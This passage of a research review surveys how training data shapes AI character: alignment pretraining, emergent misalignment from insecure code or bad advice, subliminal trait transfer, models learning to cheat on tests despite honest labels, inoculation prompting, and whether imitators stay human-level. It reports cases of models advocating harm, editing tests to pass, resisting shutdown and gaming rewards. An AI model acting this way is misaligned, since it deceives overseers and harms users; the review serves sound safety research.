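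A short statement in the prompt that the exploits were acceptable did prevent the wider damage. In a separate experiment, documents linked the exploits to particular ethical positions, which the model adopted after RL. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but are poor at overriding an old one. If so, stories about good AIs will be least effective where the pre-training text already expresses a strong opinion. Asking a model what it believes was a poor way to predict how RL would change it.

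### Aligned AIs in pre-training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. The models differed only in their training data about AI. Two were also trained on machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face a high-stakes choice and behave either well or badly.

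Each of the test's 4,174 questions offers a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They did not use the other 1,503, which came from textbook material, when writing the documents.

| What the base model read about AI | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
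|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text and documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text and documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The advantage persisted after post-training, which used SFT and training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Strangely, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs was also better aligned than the ordinary one after post-training.

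Training on the documents lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points. Developers would not have to start from scratch to use them. Adding the documents only at the very end of base-model training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were included throughout.

The documents may have worked partly because they resembled the test. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents, and the unmatched questions used the same format and dealt with similar dangers. A reader of the *Alignment Pretraining* post guessed that this resemblance explained much of the effect. Tice and colleagues accept that it may be the main reason their targeted documents did so much better than fiction.

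The researchers had tried two collections of stories. One rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a good AI, such as a happy and steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. The other had nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous entity whose name was a placeholder. Both did far worse than the targeted documents, though the second helped somewhat when the prompt identified the model as this entity. The researchers point out that most of a long story is plot and scenery. They also suspect that models this small can't apply a lesson from a quiet fictional scene to a high-stakes decision.

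That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success with stories, but the two tests differ in nearly every respect. Anthropic used larger models and stories built around an AI's own decisions, sometimes with its thoughts narrated, whereas the AI in Tice and colleagues' stories was often a minor character. The most useful experiment for story completion would compare stories that differ only in whether the AI's thoughts are narrated, but nobody has published one.

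In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting all of the training text, not just 1% of it, as the experience of a single "I" who, for example, reads *Moby Dick* or learns about forestry from a kind grandfather. The aim is for the model to learn its values together with its knowledge. They report no experiments, and existing models would have to do the rewriting.

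*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more worrying objection. It argues that a capable model could recognise the stories as fabricated, because nothing else in the training text refers to them, and come to distrust the people who made them. A reply recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It cites research by Slocum and colleagues in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little difference to how well such training worked. That finding is reassuring about current models, but it may not hold for the future models that the objection is about.

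### Larger models and conflicting lessons

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers took 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents and trained one copy of the model on the good examples and another on the bad ones. A third copy received neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

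On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about bad AIs usually behaved about as well as the one that had read about good AIs, and both did at least as well as the third. The exception was the blackmail test, where the good examples helped more. Average scores did not differ significantly on tests of agents, such as whether they secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks.

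OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment of any kind makes the subject more salient to the model. If so, the documents would work by some means other than giving the model a good character to imitate. OpenAI adds that a different mixture or more data might work better. RL is evidently another way to produce good conduct. It improved most of the conversation scores by itself, even without safety tasks. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) later reported that RL on realistic situations, aimed at beneficial traits, improved dozens of measures and that the gains carried over to areas outside the training.

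The most demanding tests are in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which used models of up to 110 billion parameters. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares the work out fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

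Replacing 164 of those assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk picks the cheapest crew against the charter reduced this to 13%. The result looks less surprising if we ask what the assignments reveal about the clerk's motive. Suppose, as an illustration, that a charter-following clerk makes the cheap choice by mistake 5% of the time and a profit-seeking one makes it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

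$$\frac{P(\text{charter}\mid D)}{P(\text{profit}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{charter})}{P(\text{profit})}\times 1^{8028}\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^{164}$$

The 8,028 ambiguous assignments leave the odds unchanged, and the other 164 divide them by about 10²¹⁰. Those 164 are the only evidence about motive in the data, and they all support the same one. Real networks do not update this cleanly. In a reversed version of the experiment, a model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks still picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time after further training in which 2% of the examples followed the charter. The practical danger for a developer is that RL might reward a few shortcuts, such as editing the test, and that these could outweigh many good stories.

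The change was not apparent in conversation. Answers from the model with the 2% of conflicting examples showed knowledge of the charter and stated a preference for following rules over making profits about as often as answers from the model without them.

Baines and colleagues also checked whether a character's principles carry over to cases that fine-tuning never demonstrates. They fine-tuned models on five of the charter's seven clauses and covered the other two only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions, which suggests that describing a good character in general terms may not be enough for a model to work out the rest.

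Replacing SFT with RL also weakened the charter's influence. In another Gemma model that did not reason before answering, the documents increased charter-following by 34% with SFT but only 8% with RL. Versions that wrote out their reasoning often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether these models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

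The researchers invented the charter, an arbitrary set of rules about matters such as registry ranks, so that pre-training would not interfere. Honesty and kindness may generalise better, because a base model's pre-training data already contains a great deal about them. Most of the results come from a single training run per condition. The researchers used published methods and expect that leading developers have better ones.

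## How imitation can teach more than was intended

Most of Baines and colleagues' crew assignments could have come from either of two quite different clerks, and every set of demonstrations leaves some ambiguity like this. What a model learns beyond the demonstrations depends on the network, its earlier training, and details of the data that people may not have noticed.

### Bad code and bad advice

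The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice when asked about subjects other than programming.

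Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or illegal suggestions. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When a user asked for ten ways to get money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are less likely to catch it.

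Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with coding data it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. They warn that these percentages are not lower limits.

The effect also appears in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good answers in the same fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Most of these models' answers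 are still fine. At a rate of 17%, someone who checked five random answers would find no misaligned ones about 40% of the time.

### Harmless-looking data

In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found similar leaps from data that, unlike insecure code, few reviewers would object to. In one case, described by Marks and colleagues, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century. Another of the paper's six datasets consists of city names, and the side effects of training on it include a pro-Israel slant.

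*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training GPT-4.1 to answer questions about taste with unpopular preferences, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder, caused emergent misalignment. Training on popular preferences did not.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automated the search for small datasets that look ordinary but make a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. They found 6,575 of these datasets, each with about 150 examples, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

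The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time, but often by answering "resisting shutdown", which about two-thirds of the datasets cause.

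These figures don't measure how often ordinary data has side effects, because the search selected for datasets that have them. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again, as Betley and colleagues had also found. But 72% of the datasets had the intended side effect in all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, so most of the effects are not specific to one model. Ye and colleagues also mention a commercial case in which data meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest after its release.

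### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A trait can pass between models through data that has nothing to do with it, so reading the data more carefully can't always help. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They made a teacher model prefer a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any references to the animal. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer that animal too. This happened when the two models had started from the same weights but not when their starting weights were independent. According to Ye and colleagues, their datasets also included code and chains of thought, and the traits included misalignment.

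A simplified version of the mathematics shows why starting weights matter. Suppose that both models start with weights θ₀ and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then change by about JΔ, where J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by

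$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the size of the step. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about, and usually moves somewhat closer. A student with different starting weights has different slopes and no such guarantee. Even with shared weights, the result covers only the direction of one small step, not how much of the trait arrives.

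Later work weakens the condition on starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairs of small base models. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much that probability rose in those runs.

| What the two Pythia models had in common | Share of runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
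|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In these models, shared starting weights are not necessary for the transfer, but they make it much stronger. In a second family, OLMo, identical models again showed the largest rise, but sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither weights nor training text.

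Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, though only 5–36% in OLMo. Students can also pick up related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite colour often came to favour similar colours.

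### Good outcomes with suspect reasoning

The experiment most relevant to imitating reasoning is in Azarbal and colleagues' *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated in 28% of its answers.

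The researchers then removed every answer that cheated, first with a model as judge and then by hand, which caught two or three more. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning that led to it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions in two ways:

- With the system prompt that encouraged cheating left in place, the model cheated less often on new problems of the same kind.
- With that prompt deleted, the model cheated significantly more often than before training, although every solution it had imitated was honest.

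The most likely cause is the reasoning that the model wrote between the problem and the program. Half of these pieces of reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model wrote about working around the wrong test if required, then chose to write the correct program first. The prompt had been removed, so nothing in the example called for this kind of reasoning, and the model learned to produce it unprompted. On new problems, it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

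The honest solutions had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-4o. They reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, but reduced it less than the same solutions did with the prompt left in. Since the difference appeared in every model, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini. They tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of whether the reasoning was responsible.

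Kutasov and colleagues did the same thing with the opposite aim. They instructed Claude to reason carefully, then deleted the instruction before training. In both cases, the behaviour moved towards following the deleted instructions. A collection of good outcomes may therefore still reflect the instructions used to write it.

### Why models learn the extra lesson

The persona selection model offers one explanation for the insecure code results. It also covers the bird names, since a person who uses such names may well live in the past. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, strengthening a single internal feature associated with "evil" AI personas made 62% of an ordinary model's answers misaligned, more than any of their harmful training data did. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that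 such patterns can be located before any harmful fine-tuning, so they are not merely a by-product of it.

In a collection of aligned human reasoning, then, everything the text reveals about its writers matters. If careful clerks all write in the style of a 1950s office manual, the agent might pick up 1950s social attitudes along with their care. If the writers are plainly performing for a reviewer, the agent might learn to do the same.

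Another possibility is that training favours the simpler rule. "Give bad answers" is simpler than "give bad answers about code and good ones about everything else", and both fit a dataset of insecure code. If the exception takes 10 bits to specify, the earlier formula for competing explanations gives the broad rule a 10-bit lead. More insecure code never reduces that lead, because both rules fit it equally well, but ten good answers on other subjects would cancel it if each were half as likely under the broad rule as under the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a model that fitted the narrow data just as well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This result loosely fits the simplicity explanation, but it could also mean that the search was too limited.

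An agent can learn too broad a rule from examples of human reasoning that lack contrast. If the clerks in the data hold every unusual invoice, the agent may learn to hold anything unusual, even when the site manager is there confirming the order. The data would also need to show a careful clerk paying some unusual invoices and giving her reasons.

Subliminal learning needs a different explanation, since lists of numbers reveal little about a character. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something like a random network that turns its bias into slight statistical shifts in its output. A student with the same internal structure can recover the bias from those shifts. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that the signal occurs mostly at the rare positions where teachers with different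 traits would have predicted different tokens.

If that is right, text that people wrote without a model's help should be free of this problem, because no person shares starting weights with the student. The text loses this protection once a model edits or translates it, as happened to some of the solutions by Du and colleagues' volunteers. Using an editing model from a different family than the student's would help, but probably not completely. Tang and colleagues mention two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered prose.

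These explanations can all be true of different cases, but statistical traces do not account well for emergent misalignment from RL. Wang and colleagues produced it in o3-mini by rewarding incorrect answers. The model wrote the answers itself, and its only guidance was a single number for each one. Some of the resulting chains of thought mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

### How well the remedies work

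Retraining on a small number of good examples is surprisingly effective against emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, this time using secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully disappeared even after five times as much training. Wang and colleagues caution that the result applies only to this type of misalignment. Developers also need to know that something is wrong before they can retrain a model to fix it.

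Changing the training prompt can prevent the problem, for example by having the user ask for the insecure code. Tan and colleagues generalised this as inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompt and removes that request after training. One line telling the model that it is a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code, from cheating on tasks and from the unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had no effect. The researchers also found early signs that the method works against subliminal learning.

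The protection is incomplete, however. Telling an inoculated model at test time that it writes insecure code could still bring out the broad misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that a fixed training prompt can make wanted as well as unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. This is a serious problem for aligned reasoning, similar to that of the clerk who is honest only while auditors are watching. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing the prompt with a removable set of extra weights that already produces the unwanted trait, partly to reduce such side effects. Azarbal proposes generating answers under a strict prompt and then reinforcing them under a more permissive one, which reverses the arrangement that caused the cheating.

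Filtering the reasoning as well as the outcomes is the obvious response to the perfect-labels experiment, but Azarbal and colleagues have not reported trying it. One of them predicted that halving the mentions of tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. In subliminal learning, where filtering has been tested, Schrodi and colleagues mostly stopped the transfer by excluding the tokens that carried the signal. When Tang and colleagues trained students directly on a teacher's probabilities, removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model. Filtering moral reasoning too strictly would also bring back the earlier problem of examples with no temptations in them.

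The evidence on human authorship is weaker than it appears. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment. Many of these documents involved villains or domination. They turned 1,000 of them into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human content and tone, and had GPT-4o-mini write another 1,000 pairs on the same themes. The results below are for Google's Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate.

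| Answers in the training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, lightly cleaned by a model | 4.6% | 32% |
| Written by a model from the same documents | 10.4% | 10% |
| Written by a model from random documents | 4.0% | comparable to the row above |

The human text did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it made the model much less coherent. Web pages make poor answers to questions, so the difference may be due to their format rather than who wrote them. Wang and colleagues found that even benign human data made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only 5–10 training steps. If human text really is worse at transmitting a bad character, it may also be worse at transmitting a good one.

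### Checks for an evaluator

Someone who has trained an agent on aligned reasoning could check it for each of these failures before using it. They should compare it with a model that has the same base and the same amount of training, but on ordinary text about the same work.

| Check | Result that would reveal a failure |
|---|---|
| Ask about subjects that the data never covers | The agent gives harmful or strange answers more often than the comparison model, so it has learned a broader character than intended |
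| Present cases where a sensible rule and a cruder one disagree | The agent holds an unusual invoice that the manager has already confirmed, so it has learned the cruder rule |
| Train a second copy on the actions without the reasoning | Misconduct is lower in the second copy, so the reasoning was teaching it |
| Train a different base model on the same data | An unwanted trait nearly vanishes, so it probably came from traces of the model that wrote or edited the data |
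| Add and remove phrases that the training prompts had in common | Conduct changes with the phrases, so good behaviour depends on them |
| Compare internal features linked to bad personas before and after training | The features become more active although the answers still look fine |

The last check can give an early warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature for a toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But the check can only find kinds of character that somebody has already linked to a feature.

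The first check takes more answers than one might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.01\times 0.99 + 0.03\times 0.97)}{(0.03-0.01)^2} \approx 765$$

answers from each model. The evaluator should also repeat the training several times with different random seeds, since some of the side effects that Ye and colleagues found did not return on a second run. A clean result from one run could equally be luck.

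## Whether an imitator's abilities stay human-like

An agent could pass all these checks and still be far more capable than the people it learned from. That would weaken the safety argument for pure imitation, which relies partly on the imitator being no more capable than a person.

### Four kinds of limit

"Human-level" could refer to an agent's skill at a single step, the breadth of its knowledge, its speed and number of copies, or whether people can follow its reasoning. An agent can easily be human-level in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, an agent that judges each invoice exactly as well as one clerk might also know the tax law of every country, check a thousand invoices a minute, and decide for reasons it never writes down.

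At most, imitation learning limits a model's skill at a single step, because the loss doesn't reward choosing a better next action than people would. But the same loss pushes the model to predict everyone in the training text, so it has to learn what all of them know. Imitation also doesn't limit the model's speed, which depends on the hardware, or the number of copies, which depends on the developer's budget. Matching people's written thoughts doesn't guarantee that those thoughts cause the model's actions.

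Speed and copying alone can greatly increase how much work an imitator does. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an imitation of a human clerk, each ten times as fast as she is. In one working day they do 10,000 days of clerical work, which would take her about 40 years.

Copies can also make up for a lack of skill if answers are easy to check. If a mathematician has a 1% chance of finding a proof in one attempt, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent copies will find it. However, keeping only the best-scoring attempt selects for high scores, much as RL does. In the faulty-program example, the best-scoring of 100 attempts would be one that edited the test about 63% of the time, even though each copy imitates people perfectly.

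### Beating the players it learned from

An imitator can sometimes exceed even the single-step skill of the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to play chess by predicting the next move in records of online games. The models saw the moves and the result as text, without a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The first two played at about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did no better than the best players it had learned from.

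Zhang and colleagues explain this as a kind of majority vote. Suppose that three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3\times 0.7^2\times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The vote is right 78.4% of the time, although no voter is right more than 70% of the time.

Developers can get a similar gain by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature τ, the model chooses action a with probability

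$$\pi_\tau(a) = \frac{\pi(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Near 0, the model almost always chooses the most likely action. Suppose that in some position players find the right move 70% of the time and make the same blunder the other 30%. A perfect imitator also finds the right move 70% of the time at temperature 1, but 84% at 0.5 and 97% at 0.25.

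The chess models needed this adjustment. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert, because its average score is the average of theirs. When they lowered the temperature of the weakest model from 1 to 0.001, it chose the best move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, which is what we would expect if the change mainly removed blunders.

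Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its players were too alike. Players rated 1,500 chose less varied moves than weaker players did, so voting cancelled out fewer individual mistakes. Voting also can't produce a good move that hardly any of the players would consider. They write that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not.

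Lowering an agent's temperature changes its conduct as well as its skill, because it favours common human behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is decent. In the faulty-program example, people edit the test 1% of the time, but their imitator does so only about once in 5,700 tasks at a temperature of 0.5. Lowering the temperature is therefore an easy way to improve safety when misconduct is rare. But if 60% of clerks pay a certain kind of suspicious invoice and 40% phone the supplier first, an imitator near temperature 0 will always pay.

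### Knowing what everyone knows

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, added two other ways for an imitator to outdo its sources. It can answer each question as the relevant specialist would, and it can combine facts that no single person knew all of. They tested both using training text that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places.

In a test of voting, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The model learned to answer over 80% of the questions correctly. In a test of specialist knowledge, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

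Combining facts from different experts was harder. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital. When asked for the capital of the person's birth country, the model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the researchers let the model write out the intermediate fact.

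The result comes from small models in an artificial setting, but it bears directly on both proposals. An agent that writes out its thoughts is well placed to combine what different people knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that today's models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people together. Writing Maya, the careful invoice checker, into the opening of a story gives the agent her way of behaving, but the network still has what it learned from everyone else.

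Abreu and colleagues don't cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had. So far, imitation can explain how an agent makes fewer mistakes than its sources and knows more than any one of them, but it is much less clear whether it can explain how an agent thinks of things that none of them could have.

### Building the limits in

Some researchers have tried to design human-like limits into AI systems instead of hoping that imitation will produce them. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out this approach (CoEm), which aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI is an AI with abilities as general as a person's. Conjecture thought that building boundable systems was much simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

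According to *What is Conjecture's research agenda?*, a CoEm that worked as intended would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. The chess models above may not meet that standard. They learned from human games and play at a human level, but their results don't show that they choose moves for human reasons.

Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful systems. Without those details, the proposal was hard to assess. In the comments on *Cognitive Emulation*, one reader complained that the plan had little connection to other safety research and would matter only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Another replied that this difference was a virtue when nobody knew how to solve the problem.

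Conjecture has since described something closer to reliable office software than to an artificial person. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software", according to a copy of its website on Longterm Wiki. Its *Cognitive Emulation* web page, which was still online in August 2026, recommends training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components. Developers would automate real workflows this way, then move on to harder ones. There appear to be no published tests comparing a CoEm's reasoning with a person's.

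To check invoices, such a system might use ordinary code to compare the amount with the signature limit and look up the supplier, and call a language model only to read a blurred scan. Someone could estimate in advance how much harm each part could do. This approach addresses much more directly than imitation does whether people can follow the reasoning, but it doesn't limit how fast the system runs or how many copies of it run. It is less clear whether anyone could build a research scientist out of such parts, since nobody can list the steps of a discovery beforehand.

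### Skills that imitation may not teach

The opposite complaint is that imitators fall short of people. One of the main examples is continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A clerk who processes invoices is slow in the first week and much better after a year, but a language model usually starts every conversation with the same weights, however many invoices it has already seen.

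Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that more imitation can't fix this. A person's brain changes as she learns. After imitation training, developers freeze the model's weights, so the model would have to reproduce the effects of all that learning using only temporary activity in the network.

Byrnes imagines a model whose training text contains nothing about linear algebra. Someone puts several textbooks on the subject into its prompt and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. Every sentence in the books explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of others, and the model has a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before producing each token. Some concepts have to be understood in order, such as matrices before eigenvectors. A person would also be lost at first,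 but would understand the same sentences after some weeks of study.

A commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself, putting what its last layer has computed into the text, where the first layer can use it for the next token. The commenter added that a model might learn to write explanations that suit it particularly well. Byrnes answered that such notes are just another chapter of the textbook, which the model must again read from scratch. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this and that pre-training might not produce the ability, but thought RL could.

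Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this remains a disagreement about how much a fixed network can do with enough text. Byrnes's argument seems strongest for work that needs a new set of concepts. The commenter pointed out that automating AI research might not need one, because the relevant fields already have well-developed ideas. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) examines which kinds of adaptation require changing a model's weights and which can come from tools outside the model.

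AI leaders disagree about how serious the gap is. Transformer reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that won't go away within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic.

If Byrnes is right, an imitator can't keep learning as people do, and this limit is probably safe. But a developer who wanted the agent to improve on the job would add a program that collects its experience and updates its weights. Byrnes says any continual learning would come from this program, not from the imitation. The safety argument for imitation would no longer cover the agent unless the program also trained it only on what people would do.

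Imitation can also fall short in physical tasks. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that vary smoothly, like steering angles. They proved that in some systems, an imitator's error while acting exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the system is stable and both expert and imitator behave smoothly and predictably. The theorem doesn't apply directly to agents that act by writing text, because words don't vary smoothly.

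### Adding reward to an imitator

Developers have mostly dealt with the shortfalls of imitation by adding RL. The Transformer article on the pace of AI progress reported that all major general-purpose models now undergo RL to improve their reasoning, and Kutasov and colleagues (2026) also describe RL building on earlier imitation in the Claude models. Leading agents are therefore imitators that RL has altered, so their abilities need not stay close to those of the people they first imitated.

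A common compromise is to charge the agent for departing from the imitator. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard form, in which training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here R is the reward, π is the agent, π₀ is the original imitator and β sets the size of the KL penalty. The best possible agent under this objective has the probabilities

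$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The agent starts from the imitator's probabilities and raises those of outputs that earn high reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this update has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Applied to the faulty program, where honest repairs score 6, workarounds score 5 and edited tests score 10, the formula gives these results:

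| Size of the penalty, β | Fix the fault | Work around it | Edit the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| 1 | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.1% | 98% |

A large penalty keeps the agent from cheating but also nearly stops it from improving. A smaller penalty lets the average score rise, but mostly because the agent edits more tests. No penalty size can separate skill from cheating, because the formula contains only the score and the imitator's probabilities.

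The same problem affects much rarer plans. Suppose the imitator gives some plan a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that always follows this plan pays

$$\ln\frac{1}{2^{-20}} = 20\ln 2 \approx 13.9$$

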